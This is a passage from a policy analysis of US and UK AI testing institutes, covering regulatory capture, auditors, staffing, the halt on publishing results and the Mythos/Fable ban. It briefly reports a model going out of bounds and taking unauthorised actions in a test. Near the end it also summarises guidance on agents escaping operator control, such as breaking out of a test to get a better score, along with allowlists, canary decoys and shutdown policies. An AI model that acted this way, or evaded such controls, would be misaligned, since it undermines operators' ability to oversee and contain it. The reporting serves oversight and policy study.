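Private auditors could take over much of the routine work, such as checking that a company follows its own safety plan, reading its internal records and repeating its tests. They can also pay market salaries, which the institute struggles to do. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, argues that competing auditors would keep improving their methods, while a law that fixed one method would soon be out of date. AVERI, which also favours auditing, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

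The case for competition depends on what the auditors compete over. Auditors have a reason to be thorough if government revokes the licences of those who miss serious problems. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient auditor could keep its licence for years before anyone could tell that its work was poor. Meanwhile, its customers would be companies that want a favourable report. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, study the auditors' independence every year, which would help only if Congress acted on the findings.

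Too few auditors would cause a different problem. Amuse on X imagines a market where only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage works like a ban. The bill reduces this risk by requiring licensed auditors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so start-ups would not need one.

No private firm can replace the institute's access to secret information unless the government shares it. A private firm also should not decide alone whether a company can sell its product, because that decision affects people who have no say in hiring the firm. Fathom itself wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early. Representative Josh Gottheimer goes further and says third-party audits alone are not enough, so he wants officials to review the most advanced models themselves.

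### Why do the companies differ?

Of the possible explanations, a company's market fits the table best. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling AI models, have taken the most detailed positions on testing and audits. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large older businesses. A company that depends on AI sales may care more about AI law and gain more from reassuring its customers. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so a shared outlook could explain the two companies' similar positions just as well.

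Whether a developer releases open models only partly explains its position on government testing. Meta may have refused to sign the European code because a downloadable model is hard to recall. But in 2024, when it was the best-known American champion of open models, Meta signed two letters in favour of a permanent US institute. xAI, which mostly sells access to closed models, signed no such letter.

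Government contracts do not predict the companies' positions well either. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI the same kind of contract, worth up to $200 million each, but the four went on to take quite different positions on AI law. Microsoft has sold software to government for decades and has said little recently about compulsory testing.

Leaders' stated beliefs about risk are also a poor guide to their companies' positions on testing. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more than Google about what they want from lawmakers. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors, but the table has the fewest entries for his company. Leaders may sincerely believe AI is dangerous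 and still disagree about whether government would reduce the danger.

With only six companies, we can't tell which of these explanations is right. Suppose three of them supported compulsory testing and three opposed it, and some unrelated trait, such as having an office in Texas, also applied to exactly three. Of the 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, one picks all the supporters and another picks all the opponents, so the trait would match the split perfectly 10% of the time by chance. With four unrelated traits, the probability that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

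The true uncertainty is larger because the companies do not decide independently. They belong to the same associations, hire one another's staff and react to the same proposals. When Amodei offered to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised to match him. Many of the table's cells are also empty, and a single new statement from Google or Meta could change the apparent pattern.

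## Does dependence on developers compromise the evaluators?

Most frontier developers cooperate with the US and UK institutes, even when they disagree about what the law should require. But a developer can stop cooperating, and an institute without access to unreleased models loses much of its purpose. So its staff might avoid awkward questions or soften a report without anyone asking them to.

### What counts as capture

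The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 paper that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An established company might welcome a licensing rule, for example, because it keeps out new competitors. A speaker on *Who Will Regulate the Regulators*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode about the paper fifty years later, calls Stigler's view "a bit extreme" but credits him with making economists ask whether regulation works as intended.

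Stigler thought researchers should deduce the purpose of a law from its effects. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any policy leaves somebody better off. A compulsory safety test might favour large companies even if lawmakers only wanted to prevent accidents.

They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should be able to show three things:

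- a definition of the public interest that is clear enough for others to challenge
- a change in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Capture can also vary in degree. In what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, developers influence an institute slightly, but the public may still gain from the flaws it finds, and the sensible response is to reform it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. A voluntary tester that found some flaws could still leave the public worse off if Congress treated its existence as a reason to displace stricter state laws.

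Companies valued weak oversight long before AI. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what Olney expected the commission to do, though scholars have often cited it as proof of regulatory capture.

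### What studies of AI policy have found

The most detailed interview study of capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. The team conducted 17 interviews in January and February of that year. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups or funders, and four with people from European or British organisations. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI.

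| How industry influences policy | What this involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and steering university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
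| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant in a market where a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

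These views predate the US institute's first testing agreements, so they can't show whether working closely with developers changed the institute. The counts record the number of interviews in which people treated a channel as important, and don't measure how well the channel works. The interviewers showed people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers.

Two studies from 2026 looked for capture in documents. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, but they also say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Their categories include cases where companies violate existing laws or interpret them contentiously. A company can break a law without influencing the officials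 who enforce it, so some of these instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. If companies were trying to overwhelm officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies control what officials know through public comments alone.

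That is reassuring about public comments, but the institutes learn about unreleased models mainly through private contact with developers, and outsiders cannot count what a company mentions or leaves out at a weekly meeting.

### Information

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models an industry in which officials struggle to build their own expertise. Knowledge is concentrated in the company, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the company regulates itself. AI policy without a public tester would look much like this, since officials would rely on what developers had chosen to test and write down. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few companies make capture even more likely.

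An institute reduces this dependence by running its own tests, but how much it learns depends on its access. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. If the developer will call the model safe either way, its assurance gives them no information. But if an institute would catch such a flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to about 9%.

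Now suppose the developer delivers the model late and withholds the version without safeguards, so the institute would catch the flaw only 20% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 17%. Officials who don't know how good the access was might find both results equally reassuring.

The threat of losing access could also influence what evaluators publish. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute weeks after the test in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds.

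This sequence looks like retaliation but does not prove it. Anthropic's pause in some outside hacking evaluations may partly explain the decision, though similar American organisations did get access. Whatever the reason, other evaluators may worry that they will lose access to the next model if they report a damaging finding.

Developers also lose by shutting out an institute. They give up skilled security help and may annoy a government that could buy their products. A company is therefore unlikely to cut off an institute permanently, but it could still refuse access to one model or delay access by a week.

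Better technology might remove some of developers' reasons for refusing a test, though they would still have to agree to it. In March 2026 the US institute began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

### Staff

Several of the institutes' senior staff have worked for the companies they evaluate. Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety according to Transformer, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research group before joining the institute in 2024. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI.

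In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the US institute, but the White House removed him after four days.

People have also moved from government to jobs with AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The British committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

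An institute that refused to hire from developers would have few qualified candidates. In an interview with Wei and colleagues, one expert compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists worked outside the industry. Former employees know how these companies build and test their models, including where a safeguard is likely to be weak. They may also have friends at their old company, or still own shares in it.

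Evaluators' future jobs may be a bigger problem than their past ones. Many of the experts who joined the US institute for the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios wants would expect to return to industry. Somebody who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it. But developers also want to hire people who are good at breaking models, so a technical evaluator may gain more by finding a serious flaw than by overlooking one. Senior managers have less incentive to find flaws, because developers would hire them partly for their contacts and knowledge of government.

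There is no public evidence that any of these people favoured a past or future employer. Kelly was still director in November 2024, when the two institutes reported that most of the publicly known attacks they tried on Anthropic's Sonnet had worked. That finding suggests she was not protecting a company she would later join, although a single joint report is weak evidence.

### Money and joint projects

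Public money pays for most of the two institutes' work, so neither depends on a developer the way a private auditor depends on its clients. The British government also took steps to limit personal conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he became chair of the taskforce in 2023, and the government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models.

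Developers do contribute to some of the UK institute's projects. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research into keeping AI systems under control, with backers including Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. The fund does not pay for evaluations, so it gives the backers little direct influence over test results. Their support could still make the institute more reluctant to fall out with them.

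The British government's wider agreements with developers create stronger pressure. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, the day it renamed the institute. It made similar agreements with OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. The OpenAI agreement covers the use of AI in public services, possible investment in data centres, and closer technical cooperation with the institute.

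The same government department therefore oversees the institute and seeks investment from the companies the institute tests. A minister who is courting OpenAI may not want a damaging report the week before a data centre announcement. But these agreements give the developers a reason to keep cooperating. The institute published the figures on Mythos 5 a year and a half after the Anthropic agreement, so the agreement did not stop it from reporting bad news about the company.

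In the United States, the clearest example of joint work is DualChem, Scale AI's set of chemistry questions. FedScoop reports that it came from a research agreement announced in February 2025. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its private partner. Any benefit to Scale therefore had to come in another form, such as prestige or later business.

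Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, said the company had asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government had chosen chemistry. So Scale did not pick a subject that suited the AI developers it sells to. The results were also unflattering to those customers. Researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

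But in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, which might let it see the private test questions before its competitors do. There is no sign that Meta has done so, but its rivals have to trust that it won't.

Whoever writes a test also helps decide what counts as dangerous. Wei and colleagues describe the choice of safety metrics as one way companies set the policy agenda. Fenkell said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could easily build more tests in any field officials cared about. If officials kept accepting that offer, they would own many tests without having learned to build one. NIST would be safer with its own copy of the questions and enough chemists to judge and replace them.

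### Shared outlook

Officials who deal with an industry every day may begin to see its problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak. It is the hardest kind of capture to detect because nobody has to offer or threaten anything.

The US institute's role as industry's main contact in government makes its dependence on developers more likely to compromise it as an evaluator. To do well in that role, it has to keep companies satisfied, but a tester sometimes has to disappoint them. Edwards quotes the institute's director, Chris Fall, welcoming the "expanded industry collaborations" of May 2026.

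Developers and the two institutes also tend to worry about the same things, particularly biological weapons and hacking. One researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that policing, military and surveillance uses were ignored because officials focused on text and image generators. Companies may prefer an evaluator that concentrates on rare disasters and leaves their customers' everyday conduct alone.

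But the institutes and the companies could agree because both are right about the biggest dangers. Governments also have their own reasons to care about weapons and hacking. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies deliberately created it for their own benefit and it harmed the public. Having worked at a developer does not necessarily make an official lenient, either. Christiano has spent much of his career trying to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, and some people leave these companies because they think their employers are reckless.

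### Could a stronger tester prevent capture?

There is a good argument that a better-equipped institute would make government less dependent on developers. Whether or not they can test AI, officials have to decide which systems to buy, which models to restrict and which laws to propose. Without their own testers, they must rely on the companies that make the models, or on competitors and campaigners with interests of their own.

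University research would be an imperfect substitute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a prominent article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had company affiliations. An institute that can run its own experiments does not have to accept such work on trust.

Testers can also protect officials from exaggerated fears, such as those Senator Ted Cruz accused AI entrepreneurs of spreading. A capable institute could test whether a cheaper rival's model was as dangerous as an established company claimed.

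Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government to resist capture, and say that full funding for NIST could reduce its reliance on industry. The companies that signed the funding letters therefore asked for much the same thing as researchers worried about those companies' influence. A developer might make that request in good faith, or because it expects to manage the institute through its control of access.

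A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical knowledge are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That may just mean they write better laws. But the staff member also warned that companies prefer to argue over technical details, because they have more data than anyone else and can usually win.

A more powerful institute might also attract pressure from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. The paper's greater concern is that teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens would try to sway a central regulator. This is a reason to give an institute a narrow job, but a weaker reason to limit its funding, since an office with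 few experts is easier for any group to mislead.

### Four conditions for independence

To be independent, an institute would need guaranteed access to models and freedom to publish what it finds, in addition to money. Its funding would have to be secure enough to last through a dispute with a large company, and its staff would need clear rules about past and future employers.

| Condition | US institute | UK institute |
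|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 before launch |
| Freedom to publish | Stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 on the administration's orders | Publishes some findings about named models, including unfavourable ones |
| Secure funding | Up to $10 million, approved one year at a time | £66 million a year, from a settlement covering several years |
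| Rules on staff moves | General federal ethics law | General civil service rules |

The UK institute does better on funding and publication, but it shares the most serious weakness, which is access to models. Congress or Parliament could require developers to submit certain models. A milder law could let companies refuse but make them publicly explain why, so that the institute would not have to choose between complaining and staying on good terms with them.

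Staff rules in both countries cover the obvious conflicts of interest. American officials generally may not work on a matter that affects their own finances, so someone who still held OpenAI shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions about OpenAI. After leaving government, American officials may never represent a new employer before it on a specific matter they handled personally. For up to two years after they leave, British officials may need permission to take a new job.

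Neither system prevents an evaluator from leaving to take a purely technical job at a developer straight away. A long ban would discourage the specialists the institutes most need, so a few months' paid leave before they start the new job might be a better compromise. An institute could also stop staff from working on a developer's models while they are negotiating for a job there.

Outsiders cannot easily judge an evaluator's independence if it does not publish its findings. The UK institute's report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions is good evidence that it will publish results a developer would rather keep private. But the institute chooses what to release, and in 2024 it withheld its results on Sonnet's biological abilities. It may have had a good security reason, though outsiders cannot check whether it did.

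The US institute has stopped publishing, which is the most suspicious change in either institute's work and a useful test case for Carpenter and Moss's definition. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed, but no law sets out the US institute's duties. A reasonable alternative standard is that the public should be able to learn how dangerous a widely used model is, unless the details would help an attacker.

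By that standard, the change harmed the public interest, and it helped any developer with an embarrassing result. But there is no public evidence that a developer asked for it, so the case for capture fails. OpenAI's blueprint of the same month would have required developers to publish the institute's findings, so OpenAI, at least, is unlikely to have asked for the change.

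## Did industry support protect the US institute's independence?

Industry support did not protect the US institute from the White House. In 2026 the administration forced out one director after four days, stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of AI models, and gave White House officials a role in running it. The institute kept testing models throughout. The companies' backing may have helped it survive, but senior members of both parties also supported it, so it is hard to tell how much difference the companies made.

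### New names and new directors

The first changes were mild. Officials said dropping "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025 reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Representative Jay Obernolte thought the institute had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that writing the institute into law was an important part of the administration's plans for AI. He wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength.

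The administration's quarrel with Anthropic then reached the institute. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Two months later Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became the institute's director and lost the job within days. The White House demanded his resignation after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

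Former employment at a developer is a legitimate concern when government appoints a tester. But the administration does not seem to have applied a general rule, because Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July. His case was not identical, since he had left OpenAI in 2021 and held a less senior post than Burns. Still, four days was too short to judge Burns's work, and the episode showed other staff that a connection with the wrong company could end their careers in government.

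His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over temporarily. He was still doing both jobs in November, which presumably left him less time to argue for the institute inside government.

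The second renaming, in autumn 2026, reveals much less about the institute than the first, because the order to say "super intelligence" applied across the executive branch. The Pentagon renamed its own AI office in November and said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### The end of public reports

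The halt to publication did more damage. In June, the week after Trump signed his order on frontier AI, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

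The same people said the White House had told the institute in May to take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements themselves seem to have survived. In July, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still described all three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as working with the institute.

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted model testing to put more weight on security, and the June order gave them much of what they wanted. This annoyed some of their colleagues, who thought the order assigned a new group work that the institute was already doing. Some officials saw the publication halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing.

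A testing institute can have good reasons to keep a result secret. A foreign intelligence service might use a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities to decide which model to steal and what to use it for. But the US institute could have left out the dangerous details and published the rest, as the UK institute did when it withheld its results on Sonnet's biological abilities.

The official reason, a temporary pause while officials designed a new system, has also become less convincing. It explains June and July much better than the three months that followed. By early August the White House had finished the testing framework that the order called for, and an official told Stanciuc that talks on next steps were under way. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November the institute was still not publishing them, according to an Associated Press story carried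 by ABC News.

### Who tests what under the June order

Trump's order, number 14409, created a second route for testing alongside the institute's voluntary agreements. It deals only with hacking. According to Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it works roughly as follows:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, with a threshold that is also secret.
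2. The NSA's director decides whether a model reaches the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer, if it is taking part, for access to the model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before any wider release.

| | US institute | NSA under the June order |
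|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Hacking, biology and chemistry | Hacking |
| Models | Those that developers submit, and foreign models that anyone can download | Those that reach the secret threshold |
| Time with an unreleased model | Depends on the agreement with the developer | Up to 30 days |
| Published assessments | None since June 2026 | None, as the process is classified |
| Power to block a release | No | No |

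The NSA is well qualified for this work because its staff carry out and defend against real cyberattacks. But its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency checks the decision. The public would be unlikely to notice if the threshold were so high that it let a dangerous model through, or so low that it delayed harmless ones.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure rooms and do not depend on money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order does not define. The federation concedes that the extra check would take time. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

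The new system's time limit is an obvious attraction for developers. They have more reason to dislike the secret threshold, because a company planning a launch cannot be sure whether its model will be covered. Security officials might also be more inclined than civilian scientists to slow a release.

The institute's part in the framework is hard to establish. In July Transformer noted reports that the institute would play a "crucial" role, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says it plays some role. But other official plans left it out. A White House memorandum on national security, published in June, has a section on AI threats that mentions security officials but not the institute. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Its named participants included the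 Commerce Department but not the institute, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

### The ban on Mythos and Fable

The clearest test of the institute's influence came in June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the models for all users. The department cited national security, according to Straight Arrow News, and relied on export controls, which limit the spread of sensitive technology abroad.

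The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and seems to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, so it was well placed to supply the evidence. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently mattered less.

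Politico's account of the first discussions, which Transformer also cites, lists somewhat different participants. It names seven officials, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. Neither list includes Fall, then the institute's director. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

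The institute's evaluations probably had little influence on the order to restrict the models, because different results probably would not have changed the decision. Nobody has reported that the officials involved were waiting for the results, and some accounts link the restrictions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which no test could have settled.

The institute may have mattered more in ending the ban. Financial Express, citing Politico, says Fall was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. If that was the real reason, somebody had to judge whether Anthropic's changes worked, and the institute was the obvious office to ask. A finding that they didn't work could have kept the models offline longer.

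But political pressure could also explain the outcome. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Officials might have based their decision on the institute's findings, or used the findings to justify a decision they had already made.

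A published assessment could show what the models were able to do in early June and what had changed three weeks later. But the administration had stopped the institute's reports that month, so outsiders cannot judge whether the ban was justified or whether it was safe to lift it.

In this case, there is no public sign that anyone weighed the technical evidence at all. Ministers and presidents often have to weigh such evidence against diplomacy, intelligence and the economy, and they may reasonably overrule their scientists, so the case does not show that the tests were poor.

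### What the developers said

Several of these companies had asked for a strong institute before 2026, so the administration's treatment of it gave them a chance to defend it. The table shows their public statements at the time. A company marked "None found" may still have objected privately.

| 2026 | Event | Public response from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House forces out Burns | None found |
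| May | Announcement of three testing agreements disappears | None found |
| June | White House halts publication | None found, though OpenAI reportedly defended the institute in private |
| July | Fall resigns | None found |
| August | White House finishes the testing framework | OpenAI said shortly beforehand that it had pushed for a central role for the institute |
| October and November | White House takes closer control of staff | None found |

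OpenAI did the most to support the institute. By June it was among the companies that had talked to administration officials about the institute's importance and preserving its power, according to Hindustan Times. Just before the framework was due, OpenAI made its position public in a newsletter, writing that it had pressed the administration and members of Congress to give the institute "a central role" in deciding which models needed review, what criteria should apply and how quickly reviews should happen.

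This fits OpenAI's earlier requests and is better evidence of support than a joint letter. The company was taking sides in a dispute within the government, and Cairncross and his allies were winning. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it wanted predictable reviews.

On 2 June, OpenAI proposed that developers publish the institute's findings about their models. About a week later, the White House stopped the institute's own reports. OpenAI's newsletter defended the institute but did not mention this or the loss of two directors, and it called the administration's expected framework an important step. OpenAI may have cared more about fast and predictable reviews than about openness, or it may have thought it would lose its influence if it criticised the administration publicly.

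Anthropic had urged the White House in March 2025 to keep and strengthen the institute, but a search turned up no public statement from the company about the events of 2026. Its silence doesn't necessarily mean it had lost interest. Defending Burns would have reinforced the suspicion that he was loyal to the company. In June, Anthropic also needed the Commerce Department to lift the ban on its models, and complaining about the treatment of the department's testers could have made that harder.

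Google's position is less clear. After Anthropic's models returned to the market, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. NDTV points out that the institute is already responsible for evaluating AI systems and building technical standards. A body like the one he proposed could have more power than the institute, but industry would lead it. His proposal shows that he was looking elsewhere for a solution while the institute was losing ground, but it doesn't show that Google opposed the institute.

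The companies had one strong form of pressure. An institute needs their unreleased models, so a developer could have refused to submit any more until the government allowed the results to be published. There is no sign that any company did. Refusing would have been risky with an administration that had just taken a competitor's models off the market, and it might have harmed the institute it was meant to help. The company would also have been fighting for officials' right to publish embarrassing findings about its own products.

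Supporting the institute's existence is different from supporting its independence. A developer loses free security advice and a useful contact in government if the institute closes, but loses little if it stays open and reports only to officials, an arrangement the developer may even prefer.

### Work that continues

On 16 October the institute, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, published guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control. The guidance is good evidence that the institute can still do useful technical work. According to ExecutiveGov, it draws on the institute's experience of running secure tests on frontier models.

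It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. An agent that attacks a website because a criminal told it to would not count, for example, while one that broke out of a test to get a better score would. The Vanguard USA describes several of the ten practices:

- Developers should let agents reach only an approved list of network addresses, and should watch especially closely for ways an agent could copy a model.
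- They should plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets somewhere it should not be.
- They should have a policy for shutting agents down if the monitoring system fails or somebody tampers with it.
- Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before training starts or resumes.

Companies should also report incidents and near misses to the institute and the NSA, though reporting is voluntary. If they do, the institute could learn about dangerous behaviour during training, months before anyone submits a model for testing. It could also discover a problem that several companies share without knowing it.

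The guidance is weak evidence about whether the institute is free to criticise a developer, because it gives general advice and does not assess any company's model. The White House has allowed the institute to publish documents that the whole industry can accept. The last of the ten practices encourages developers to share details of incidents with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, but the institute itself was still not publishing its findings about their models.

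### Closer to the White House

White House officials began to share control of the institute well before the autumn. According to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised on 12 October, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it around April. Burns lost his job that month. The report said the administration now planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

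In November ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that institute staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages, or the administration may have settled for informal reporting instead of a formal move. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

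Closer control could make the institute more effective. It had good evaluators in 2026 but was mostly absent when the president's advisers made decisions. With three of its senior people working in the White House, those advisers might at least consult them before the next ban. Kratsios had already told Congress that the institute needed more resources, as FedScoop reported, and he would now have a direct interest in getting them. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press expected the move to bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding.

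The other possibility is that political officials will decide what the institute is allowed to find. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross had already helped stop its public reports, and he would be one of two people supervising its senior staff.

Developers are equally at risk, though less obviously, because an administration that could soften a report about a company it liked could also make a report about a company it disliked harsher. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after the events of February, April and June. A developer that wants officials to treat it fairly should therefore want the testers to be independent of the president, even if it would prefer them to keep their results confidential.

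No public evidence shows that anyone in the White House has changed a test result, but outsiders could not discover such a change if the results stay secret. Both readings could be true, since the same officials could give the institute more money and influence but less freedom. The loss of freedom has better support so far, because the publication halt has already happened, while the extra money still depended on Congress in November.

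The institute could also lose part of its purpose to private firms. In October, Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. On 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include no role for the institute.

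Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Public testers can use classified information. They can also publish results that no client would pay to have published, but the US institute currently cannot.

### Is the UK institute any safer?

Like its US counterpart, the UK institute has links to the head of government and the intelligence services. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, also advises the prime minister. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

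Links to political leaders have affected the two institutes differently. Leung can take the UK institute's findings directly to the prime minister, and the institute has continued to publish, including its unflattering figures on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the United States, the president's officials gained more control over the institute, and its reports stopped. Close ties to political leaders seem to give testers influence when the leaders want technical advice, and to threaten testers' independence when the leaders mainly want control.

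The UK institute's access to officials is easier to observe than its effect on their decisions. Britain has also faced no publicly known choice as difficult as the American one over Mythos and Fable, so nobody has seen how its government would respond to politically inconvenient findings from the institute.

British ministers, too, could probably stop their institute from publishing. Becoming an arm's-length body would give it some protection, but a future prime minister who disliked its reports could still replace its leaders or cut its budget.
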